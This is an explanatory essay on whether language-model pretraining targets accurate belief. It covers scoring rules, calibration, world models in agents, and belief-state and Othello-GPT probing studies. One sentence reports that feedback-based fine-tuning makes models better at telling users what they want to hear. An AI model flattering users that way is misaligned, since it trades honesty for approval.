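# Whether predictive pretraining makes accurate belief a direct target for language models

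## What does next-token training reward, and what would make accurate belief its direct target?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana" (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). To produce text, one picks a token with a fairly high probability, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

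Developers build language models mainly by training them on existing text, which nobody needs to label as true or false. The only feedback is which token came next. Yet the resulting models answer many factual questions correctly, and there are two plausible explanations. One is that training teaches facts about the world and has accurate belief as its target. The other is that training teaches what people tend to write, and truth matters only where it helps predict that. Choosing between them depends on what the training measures and on what it means for a procedure without intentions to have a target.

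### The stages of training

The first and longest stage is pretraining. As Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, the developers feed the model the beginning of a passage, such as a Wikipedia article, and the model returns probabilities for the next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities, so that the actual next token would get a higher probability if the model saw the same beginning again. The model is trained this way on every token after the first, so a passage of five tokens provides four predictions.

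*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model family with published training data, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining was followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of specialised text, then training on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, depending on the model's size. The later stages lean towards mathematics, code, reasoning and instruction following. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), midtraining uses about 1.9 trillion tokens. It makes the parameter adjustments smaller, lengthens the text the model can take in from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, and shifts the data towards long documents, reasoning and records of AI agents at work. None of these changes replaces next-token prediction.

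Pretraining, now usually followed by midtraining, produces a base model, which has had no further training to follow instructions or answer well. A current base model approximates a mixture of text that its developers put together, rather than the open web as it stands. They chose the last part of that mixture with particular care.

Post-training turns the base model into something like a chat assistant. One common step, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on examples of good answers, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that its objective is still next-token prediction. Training can therefore keep targeting prediction after pretraining ends. The objective changes more in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate several answers to the same prompt and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. This rewards what raters like, and Herrmann and Levinstein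 remark drily that such methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear. Because other kinds of feedback also shape a chat product, its truthfulness is weak evidence about pretraining, and base models are the better test.

### The log loss

Next-token training penalizes a model using the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and "Canberra" is one token. A model that gave it a probability of 0.8 has a loss of −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while a model that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 nats. The loss is zero at a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

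A good forecast can still have a high loss on a single token, but training lowers the average loss over a huge number of tokens. As an example with invented figures, suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the training text continues with "Canberra" 80% of the time and with "a" the other 20%, as in "a planned city". Three models that divide their probability differently between these two tokens would have the following average losses.

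| Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "a" | Average loss (nats) | Excess over the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.929 | 0.429 |

A model does best by matching the frequencies in the text, and in this example overconfidence raises the loss more than indecision does. The 0.8 is a forecast of wording rather than a sign of doubt about which city is the capital, since both continuations are true. A system completely certain about Australian geography would still do best to put 0.8 on "Canberra" here.

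The same holds in general. Write *p* for the probabilities of the next token *x* in the text, given the context *c* (the tokens before it), and *q* for the model's probabilities. For a given context, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x\mid c)\ln q(x\mid c) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x\mid c)\ln p(x\mid c)}_{\text{entropy of the text}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x\mid c)\ln\frac{p(x\mid c)}{q(x\mid c)}}_{\text{divergence of the model from the text}}$$

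The right side follows from the left by writing *q* inside the logarithm as *p* times *q/p* and separating the two factors. The divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is never negative, and it is zero only if *q* equals *p* for every token. To prove this, we substitute *q/p* for *z* in the inequality ln *z* ≤ *z* − 1, which is an equality only at *z* = 1, and average over *p*. Averaging either side of the equation over all contexts gives the loss that training lowers.

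Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use this decomposition in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* and stress that the entropy is a property of the data, not the model. Training cannot reduce it, but a longer context can, because more preceding text never makes the next token less predictable on average. Training can reduce only the divergence, so the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the text given the context.

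*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates how much divergence is left in practice for contexts of 512 bytes, roughly a paragraph. The best publicly released model in its comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte. The paper puts the lowest loss any model could reach with that much context at 0.593, based on extrapolation from the losses of released models. If that is about right, some 7% of Kimi-K2-Base's loss was error and the rest came from unpredictability in the text. The 7% is a rough figure because that estimate relies on a curve fitted to the losses of imperfect models.

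### Strictly proper scoring rules

The log loss belongs to a family of penalties that statisticians studied long before language models, at first to judge weather forecasts. A scoring rule takes a stated probability distribution and the outcome that occurred, and returns a number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write *S*(*P*, *Q*) for the average penalty when someone states the distribution *P* and outcomes in fact follow *Q*. The rule is proper if

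$$S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)\quad\text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *P* = *Q*. In words, the expected penalty is lowest only when the stated probabilities equal the true ones.

Some penalties that look sensible are not strictly proper. One such penalty is one minus the probability given to what happened. In the Canberra example, its average is 0.8 − 0.6*q*, where *q* is the probability given to "Canberra". Stating the true figure of 0.8 gives an average penalty of 0.32, while claiming certainty gives only 0.20, so a model trained on this rule would learn to put all its probability on the most common continuation. The log loss is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). Any argument that rests on strict propriety alone therefore applies to both.

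People have used these rules both to elicit honest reports of existing beliefs and to fit models to data, and the two uses are easily confused. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), which traces the general idea back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, begins with a forecaster who already has an opinion. *Q* is what she believes, and a strictly proper rule gives her no incentive to state anything else. In estimation, *Q* is the distribution that produced the data, and one adjusts a model until its average penalty on the data is as low as possible. This second use doesn't require a belief or anyone who cares about the score.

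Pretraining is estimation, and the result that fits it best is a theorem in Waghmare and Ziegel's review about outcomes that depend on a known circumstance. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the expected penalty is lowest only if the stated distribution equals the true distribution of the outcome given the circumstance, for almost every circumstance that occurs. If the circumstance is the preceding text and the outcome is the next token, this is the same conclusion the decomposition gave. Because the theorem covers only circumstances that occur, the loss doesn't directly constrain what a model does with kinds of prompts that never appear in the training text, and its behaviour there depends on how it generalises.

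The theorem also describes only where the minimum lies, not whether training reaches it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that a base model would need a prohibitive amount of data to match its training distribution exactly, but argues that training should achieve a weaker property, a form of calibration. Suppose the strings to which a model gives more than some threshold probability receive 60% of its probability in total but make up only 50% of the text. Scaling all of those probabilities down slightly would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this simple correction has not finished training until the mismatch is gone. Consistent with this, the paper cites evidence that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

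Kalai and colleagues show that even a calibrated model is bound to produce some falsehoods. In their example, no pattern connects people's names to their birthdays, so if the training text never gave someone's birthday, the best available forecast spreads its probability over the whole year. A date sampled from that forecast will almost certainly be wrong. They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. (Real text does contain errors, and base models may copy them.) The even spread is still a fair statement of what can be inferred from the text, and the falsehood arises when a program turns it into a single confident date. Wrong answers from a base model are therefore poor evidence, by themselves, that its internal states are inaccurate.

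### Three senses of "direct target"

Unlike a token, a belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and guides what its holder does. In a language model, Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation that marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and that the model uses to produce its output. They also require this representation to be reasonably accurate, consistent across rewordings and logical combinations, and the same across subjects. They leave open whether any model has such states, calling it "a live hypothesis".

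Accuracy is the fit between a belief and the world. For all-or-nothing beliefs, one can measure it by counting how many are true. For degrees of belief, Herrmann and Levinstein propose a strictly proper scoring rule, which is the same mathematics as before applied to beliefs instead of token probabilities. A degree of belief of 0.99 that Canberra is the capital of Australia gets a log penalty of 0.01 because the claim is true, whereas a probability of 0.99 for the token "Canberra" was the worst forecast in the table above. Honest and correct probabilities do best in either case, but the theory of scoring rules doesn't determine which of the two one ought to score.

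The claim that accurate belief is a direct target of pretraining can mean at least three things. The example of a delivery firm that pays its drivers only for parcels that arrive on time is enough to distinguish them.

The *target of the loss* is what the penalty measures, regardless of what happens inside the system. For the firm, the target is punctual delivery. Two drivers with the same record earn the same pay, even if one knows the town well and the other follows a colleague's van. In next-token training, the penalty depends on a token and the probability the model gave it, and the formula has no term for whether a sentence is true. The log loss does measure accuracy in a narrow sense, since text is part of the world and a forecast of text can be more or less accurate, but this is different from accuracy about what the text describes, such as Australia.

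A *target of selection* is a property of internal states that training keeps because states with that property lower the loss. After some years, the firm's remaining drivers will probably know the streets well, because that knowledge helps them deliver parcels on time. Most of them may also like football, but the pay scheme did not select for that. If the firm gives drivers satellite navigation, knowing the streets may no longer affect their pay, and the scheme would then stop selecting for it. Whether accuracy is a target of selection therefore depends on the circumstances. The formula for the loss does not settle the question, so each subject needs its own evidence.

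Some sceptics argue that a bare language model knows nothing because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument infers how a system meets its objective from what the objective is. Humans are partly the product of a process that favours reproduction, yet they track the truth in some domains as a by-product. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) similarly argues that although developers optimise the model for next-token prediction, it doesn't follow that the model does nothing else. Both points seem right, but they show only that truth could be a means to prediction, not that it is one. And if training favours accuracy only because it improves predictions of text, that accuracy is instrumental, and some people would refuse to call it a direct target.

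A state's *standard of correctness* is what it must achieve in order not to be defective. Most philosophers take truth to be the standard for belief. If a driver believes that the bridge is open when it is closed, the belief is mistaken, even on a day when none of the parcels has to cross the river. A state could be reliably accurate without having truth as its standard. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that this is at best true of the internal states of a purely pretrained model, while suitable fine-tuning could change this.

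Whether accurate belief is a target can depend on the sense of "target". The delivery firm's pay formula doesn't measure knowledge of the streets, but the scheme may well select for it, and a false belief about the bridge is defective whatever the scheme does. All three points might also hold for a language model, or its false beliefs might not be defective independently of training. If one person denies that pretraining targets truth because the loss is computed only from tokens, and another affirms it because base models have learned a lot of geography, they may not actually disagree.

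The question matters beyond machine learning because people usually explain good reasoning by what the reasoner wants. A gambler studies the horses carefully because he wants to win, and a doctor weighs test results because she wants the patient to recover. In both cases, accuracy serves a goal. Pretraining may be an exception, since it adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a penalty without requiring the model to want a low one. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that even if language models have no desires, true beliefs could still explain their skilful performance. If a system can be trained to be accurate without having any goal, its good reasoning need not be explained by what it wants. That would bear on an old philosophical dispute over whether evidence gives a thinker reason to believe something only because of the thinker's goals.

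## Is accuracy rewarded without serving any further goal?

Next-token training scores a model's predictions directly. Natural selection can also make animals accurate, but only where accuracy helps them survive and reproduce. The strongest argument that pretraining rewards accuracy as such rests on this difference between scoring a learner's predictions and rewarding an agent for outcomes.

### One decision

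Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass, and its evidence supports a 10% chance of a predator. Fleeing always works and uses 1 unit of energy. Staying does harm equivalent to 100 units if there is a predator and none otherwise. If the animal's credence (its degree of belief) in a predator is *q*, it expects staying to do 100*q* units of harm, so it flees whenever *q* is above 0.01. A learner hears the same rustles but only states the probability of a predator, for which it receives a log loss. On average, the two would do as follows.

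| Credence in a predator | What the animal does | Animal's expected cost | Learner's expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | stays | 10 | 0.534 |
| 0.1 | flees | 1 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | flees | 1 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | flees | 1 | 2.083 |

An animal with a credence of 0.5 overestimates the 0.1 probability of a predator fivefold, but it still leaves the grass, so the error does it no harm. If a finer estimate took more brain tissue or more time, natural selection would favour the cruder one. The learner's expected loss, by contrast, is lowest at 0.1 and rises as the credence moves away from it in either direction. A credence of 0.005 has a lower expected log loss than 0.5 but is worse for the animal, because it's the only credence in the table that leaves the animal in the grass with the predator.

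To explain why the animal's credence is above 0.01, one has to mention what it stands to lose. The evidence and the score are enough to explain why the learner's is near 0.1. (The learner in the example gets its score from predators, while a language model gets its score from words, and words about predators can be wrong.)

### Useful false beliefs

Some philosophers and psychologists have argued that natural selection can favour errors, not merely tolerate them. McKay and Dennett (2009) review the argument in *The evolution of misbelief*, including an example from the philosopher Stephen Stich. An animal that wrongly takes a food to be poisonous misses a meal, while one that wrongly takes a food to be safe may die. An animal that judges food to be poisonous too often might therefore leave more offspring than an unbiased one. Psychologists call this idea error management theory and have used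 it to explain, for example, why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest in them.

McKay and Dennett doubt that such cases need to involve false beliefs. People look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure it's empty. If they had to bet their lives on whether a car was coming, they might well bet that it wasn't. They look because looking takes little effort, and they believe only that there might be a car. Stich's animal could likewise avoid a food that it considers probably safe. When one mistake would be much worse than the other, an agent has reason to act on a small probability, but it doesn't need to exaggerate that probability to do so. In the table, too, the animal does equally well with a credence of 0.5 or 0.1.

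The cases that survive their review are positive illusions, unrealistically favourable views of oneself, one's family or one's prospects. In one study they cite, of men diagnosed with AIDS in the 1980s, those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for age, time since diagnosis, self-reported health and number of symptoms. This is still a correlation, and the men who accepted death may have sensed something about their health that these measures missed. If the effect is real, one proposed mechanism is that optimism dampens the body's response to stress. A more cautious or bolder rule for action couldn't produce this benefit, because the benefit comes from holding the belief.

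Perhaps the sharpest contrast between the learner and the agent is that such an illusion cannot improve anything in pretraining. The next token is already in the training text when the model predicts it, so optimism cannot change it.

Researchers disagree about how often false beliefs are beneficial. McKay and Dennett report in *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009) that some researchers who commented on the article doubted there was convincing evidence of any beneficial false beliefs, while others thought the evidence obvious. McKay and Dennett themselves think survival's "exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances". If so, outcomes must usually reward accuracy more than the predator example suggests.

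### Many decisions

Error seems to do little harm in the example partly because the animal has only one decision to make. Suppose it can also move its young to another den, at a loss of 30, and that leaving them where they are means a loss of 100 if there is a predator. It should move them if its credence is above 0.3. With the exaggerated credence of 0.5, it moves them and loses 30. With the accurate credence of 0.1, it leaves them and loses 10 on average. The exaggeration therefore increases its average loss by 20. Any further decision whose threshold lies between 0.1 and 0.5 would add to that loss, and an animal that faced enough different decisions would lose something from any error in its credence.

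The statistician Mark Schervish generalized this connection in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), which introduced a method of comparing forecasters that includes both proper scoring rules and simple two-option decisions as special cases. With the underlying result, one can build the log loss entirely out of two-option decisions. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces that result to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

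In a decision with threshold *c*, one acts if one's credence *q* is above *c*. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, subtracts the unavoidable loss and rescales the rest so that the losses from the two possible mistakes add up to 1. The loss is then 1 − *c* for failing to act when the event happens and *c* for acting when it doesn't. For the fleeing animal, staying when there is a predator is 99 units worse than fleeing, and fleeing from nothing is 1 unit worse than staying. Dividing both by 100 gives 0.99 and 0.01, so *c* is 0.01, as before.

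Now add up the mistakes over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and give each threshold a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)). If the event happens, the mistakes are at thresholds above *q*, where one failed to act:

$$\int_q^1 (1-c)\,\frac{dc}{c(1-c)}=\int_q^1\frac{dc}{c}=-\ln q$$

If it doesn't happen, the mistakes are at thresholds below *q*, where one acted for nothing:

$$\int_0^q c\,\frac{dc}{c(1-c)}=\int_0^q\frac{dc}{1-c}=-\ln(1-q)$$

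These are the log losses for the two outcomes. A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − *q*)² and *q*², which is the Brier score. Conversely, any strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form with some positive weighting, provided the score is smooth enough. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) contains a short proof. A token has many possible values, but one can turn its prediction into a series of yes-or-no questions (is it "Canberra"? if not, is it "a"?), and the log losses on the answers add up to the log loss on the token.

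The same method shows where the cost of an error comes from. If the correct probability is *p* and one states *q*, the two lead to different actions only at thresholds between them, and the expected excess loss is

$$\int_{\min(p,q)}^{\max(p,q)}\frac{|c-p|}{c(1-c)}\,dc.$$

For *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5, this is 0.368 nats, the difference between the two rows of the table. Moving the young is one of the decisions that contribute to it, but fleeing contributes nothing because its threshold of 0.01 is outside the range.

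### Is "direct" accuracy just accuracy for many decisions?

Levinstein's pragmatist would say that accuracy serves practical goals, at least for people. You have a credence about rain before you know whether it will guide you on umbrellas, picnics or bets, and a scoring rule sums up how much you expect to lose from a mistaken credence across all of these decisions. This also explains why a score should be strictly proper, which Levinstein finds hard to explain if accuracy is valuable only for its own sake. If you might face a decision with any threshold for acting, you have a practical reason to use a strictly proper score. That rules out the absolute distance between credence and truth, which looks like a natural measure of inaccuracy but, for a yes-or-no event, is the same penalty that favoured false certainty about "Canberra".

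For pretraining, the pragmatist's reading is less convincing. The log loss is mathematically equal to a sum over decisions, but the model faces none of those decisions, and nobody has to list them to compute the loss. The weights also don't suit any ordinary decision-maker. They are 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 101 at 0.01 and about 1,001 at 0.001, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that they have no finite total, so calling the log loss a weighted average of decisions is slightly loose. In Levinstein's construction, the total of the weights is the average stake that an agent expects, so only an agent with infinite expected stakes would arrive at exactly the log loss. In his example, a credence of 0.01 that your house will burn down this year would justify much more insurance than a credence of 0.0001, but one in a million and one in ten million are the same for practical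 purposes, even though the log loss scores them differently.

Still, Schervish's result removes part of the case for the learner. An agent that faces a wide enough range of decisions does best on average only if its credences are accurate, and the same is true of the learner. Outcome rewards therefore don't always leave room for errors that scores would penalize.

The idea of accuracy also doesn't determine how bad each error is. Suppose again that the correct probability is 0.1, and compare forecasts of 0.005 and 0.2. Under the Brier score, 0.005 is slightly better, with an expected excess loss of 0.0090 against 0.0100. Under the log loss, 0.2 is much better, with 0.037 against 0.209, because the log loss puts so much of its weight on low thresholds. Both expected scores are lowest at 0.1, so the choice between them matters only for a forecaster that can't avoid some error.

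The remaining difference between the agent and the learner is where their weights come from. The agent's weights depend on what it has at stake, while the learner's come from a formula and would be the same even if the learner had nothing at stake.

### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that even an agent rewarded only for achieving goals must carry an accurate predictive model of its environment if it is good enough at a wide range of them. This world model estimates, for every state and action, how likely each next state is. The proof does not depend on how the agent learned or how it works inside.

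They do make strong assumptions about the environment. It has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. The goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, and alternatives between such sequences. The agent must be able to handle sequences up to some length *n*, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. An observer can then recover each transition probability *P* from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

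$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. The agent's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing, and because the agent is competent, this is evidence about which is more likely to succeed. Enough of these choices determine the probability. This is a little like finding someone's credence in rain by offering them bets at different prices, except that the agent's competence makes its choices reflect the real probability and not merely its opinion.

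For an agent with *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the formula limits the error to 0.045 for a transition with probability 0.1 and to 0.0047 for one with probability 0.001. The second limit is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could treat that transition as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that imperfect agents need not learn rare transitions. They also prove that agents with only immediate goals, which they must reach with their next action, need no world model at all. That theorem is about agents that reveal only their actions, so it does not cover next-token prediction, which may look similarly short-sighted but requires a language model to output probabilities and scores it on them.

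They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the recovered model's average error still fell as the agents could handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment's state, and shows that a narrower set of goals is enough. Neither result establishes that the agent has beliefs. Richens and colleagues say that they prove the agent's behaviour encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

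Training an agent on varied goals can therefore produce much of the accuracy that scoring its predictions would. So finding an accurate world model inside a system is weak evidence that its training rewarded accuracy directly. The goals also affect which parts of the world the model has to cover. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a world model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. One might expect pretraining to produce more even coverage, since it doesn't depend on the model having a purpose.

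### Common and rare subjects

It isn't, because the loss that training lowers is an average over all the text. If *f*(*c*) is now the frequency of a context *c* in that text, the part of the loss that training can reduce is

$$\sum_c f(c)\times(\text{divergence of the model from the text in context } c).$$

Suppose one token in 1,000 is about football and one in 10 million is about a rare disease. Reducing the divergence on football tokens by 0.001 nats lowers the average loss by 10⁻⁶ nats. Reducing it on disease tokens by 1 nat lowers the average loss by only 10⁻⁷ nats, a tenth as much.

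With unlimited capacity and data, these weights would do no harm, because the model could match the text on the disease as closely as the text on football. Real models have a fixed number of parameters and limited training, so getting some things right leaves them less able to get others right.

A model might be too small to distinguish two similar snakes. Suppose 90% of the passages about their bites concern a common snake, and the next word is "harmless" in 90% of those. The other 10% concern a rare snake, and the next word is "harmless" in only 10% of those. If the model has to use a single probability for both, its expected loss is lowest at the overall frequency, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. That is off by 0.08 for the common snake and by 0.72 for the rare one. Anyone treating the bites would rather have the larger error on the common snake, because a false "harmless" could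 kill someone.

People also give some subjects more weight than others. Levinstein says that a credence about rain should count for more in someone's overall score than one about whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, because we are much more likely to bet on rain. Any overall measure of accuracy needs some such weights. In pretraining, they come from how often people write about something and which texts the developers include. Developers choose those texts with purposes in mind. The developers of Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon, for example, shifted the later stages of training towards reasoning. So developers' goals can influence what a model gets right even if the model has no goals. If developers added enough passages about the rare snake to match the number about the common one, the best shared probability of "harmless" would fall from 0.82 to 0.5, even though neither snake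 had become more dangerous.

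## Does predicting text select for a model of the world behind it?

How often people write about a subject determines how much it counts in the loss, but not what a model must learn in order to predict text about it. The model might learn only which words tend to follow which, but many researchers think it has to learn more, because text records things that happen in the world. A weather report depends on the weather, and the list of moves in a chess game depends on the positions on the board. They argue that the best predictions of such text have to take into account the processes it depends on.

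### Why prediction can be harder than writing

The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). (GPTs are the kind of language model behind ChatGPT.) He credits OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever with the idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

Yudkowsky adds that a predictor may need abilities that the writer didn't. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer only has to choose primes and multiply them, but a model has to factor 8633 to predict the numbers that follow it. If the writer drew both primes at random from the 21 that have two digits, a model that ignores the product has an expected loss of ln 21, or 3.04 nats, on the first factor. A model that can factor has an expected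 loss of at most ln 2, or 0.69, because only the order of the two primes is uncertain. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers, but a model that could would have a lower loss.

To predict the numbers in a scientific paper's results section well, a model would have to anticipate how the experiment turned out, whereas the scientists only had to write down what they measured.

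Yudkowsky concludes that the task of a language model is harder than being a human. In the comments, one reader objects that being a human has no ceiling at human intelligence either, because more intelligent people do better at it. Another reader defends Yudkowsky's sentence, saying that practically every task is harder in this sense, including calculating the digits of pi, but that many people get this wrong. Another defender grants a critic's point that the lowest possible loss says little about what a particular network will achieve. The narrower claim still seems right that the loss keeps rewarding better inference about the world after a model reaches the level of the people who wrote the text.

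### One of two coins

In simple cases, one can calculate exactly what the best predictor has to infer. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, doesn't say which, and writes down the results of flipping it. The first coin lands heads with a chance of 0.9 and the second with a chance of 0.1. Before the first flip, the best forecast of heads is 0.5. If the first flip is a head, the probability that it came from the first coin is

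$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1}=0.9,$$

and the probability of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that has learned only the overall frequency of heads stays at 0.5 and has an expected loss of 0.693 nats on the second flip. The best predictor's expected loss is 0.471. The loss contains no term for which coin it is, but a model can't reach 0.471 without using the first flip as evidence about the coin.

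It doesn't have to represent the coin as a coin, though. If *b* is the probability of the first coin, the probability of another head is 0.1 + 0.8*b*, so either number can be worked out from the other. A program could also count heads minus tails and look up the right forecast for each count in a table. The best predictor needs some internal quantity that carries the same information as *b*, in whatever form. (Whether carrying that information amounts to believing something about the coin is a separate, philosophical question.)

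If the person sometimes swaps the coins between flips, the example becomes a hidden Markov model. This is a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. An ideal observer's probabilities for the hidden states are called a belief state, although the mathematics doesn't require a believer. Write the belief state as a row of numbers *η*, and let the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ contain the probability, for each pair of states, of producing token *x* while moving from one to the other. After *x*, the new belief state is

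$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is just the sum of the entries above it. For the unswapped coins, a head turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.45, 0.05), and dividing by 0.5 gives (0.9, 0.1).

### Belief states inside networks

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for these belief states in transformers, the type of network that most language models use. They trained a small transformer to predict the output of a process with three hidden states, giving the network only the tokens. When plotted, the belief states that an observer of this process can reach form a fractal, a pattern with detail at ever smaller scales.

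The team then fitted a linear map from the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction) to the correct belief states. The 64-dimensional activations contained a flat image of the same fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the team shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fitted map sent every point to the centre, so the fitting alone did not produce the fractal.

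In that process, as with the coins, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so the network might have encoded only those probabilities. A second process produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. An observer who knows where a group of three begins gives the second bit even odds regardless of the first, but needs the first bit to predict the third. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that contexts with nearby belief states must lead to similar forecasts of the whole future, but many of the 36 belief states in this process lead to the same forecast of the next token. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations matched distances between the correct belief states (with an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than distances between next-token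 forecasts (0.31). Training on one token at a time had produced distinctions that matter only for later tokens.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, so it isn't peculiar to transformers. The match is never perfect, however. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on a version of the three-state process for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The error in the encoded belief states fell along with the prediction error. But in one run ten times longer still, the belief-state error later rose a little and then seemed to level off. A finite transformer can't compute the exact probabilities, so it may learn an approximation instead.

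These were tiny networks that had trained on nothing else. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly released language models without further training. They gave each model long strings of the letters F, Q and V generated by 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which they had invented for the study. Linear maps from the models' activations recovered the belief states with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the team edited the activations to encode a different belief state, the models' predictions moved towards those implied by that state. Inserting a random belief state had no such effect.

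The evidence is less complete than these figures make it seem. The team chose processes that the models could predict well. The edits also changed the part of the activations that encodes the next-token forecast, and Balcells and colleagues say this part alone could explain the shift. The models typically forecast tokens only about as well as a predictor that uses the last three to five letters. Because the letter sequences contain no statements, the results concern the hidden causes of tokens and don't show whether a model can tell true statements from false ones.

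### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind is older and uses a board game. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares such as "E3". The network received no rules and no picture of the board, and its 60 tokens started out as unrelated symbols, so it began with no information that C4 is next to B4.

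The model's most probable next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and only 0.01% of the time after. To test whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on games that included the missing opening, that copy still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the network's activations whether each square is empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, or about one per board, compared with at least 25% for the untrained network.

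A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so the team also edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, for example from a white disc to a black one. They then compared the network's forecasts with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of wrong moves was 0.12, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. For another 1,000 positions that could never occur in a legal game, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The network's forecasts followed the edited board even though that board contradicted the list of moves, which is hard to explain if the network had only learned which moves tend to follow which.

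*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later re-analysed the same network and simplified the result. According to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), linear probes do work if one labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. These labels suit the task better because the rules for a legal move have the same form for both players. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that other researchers found linear board representations even in single-layer transformers.

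Other findings suggest that the board model is less complete. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict Othello moves and then fine-tuned them (trained them a little more) on new tasks. A network fine-tuned to output the whole board often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. Across five network designs, the networks also tended to treat two different boards more alike if they had the same legal moves.

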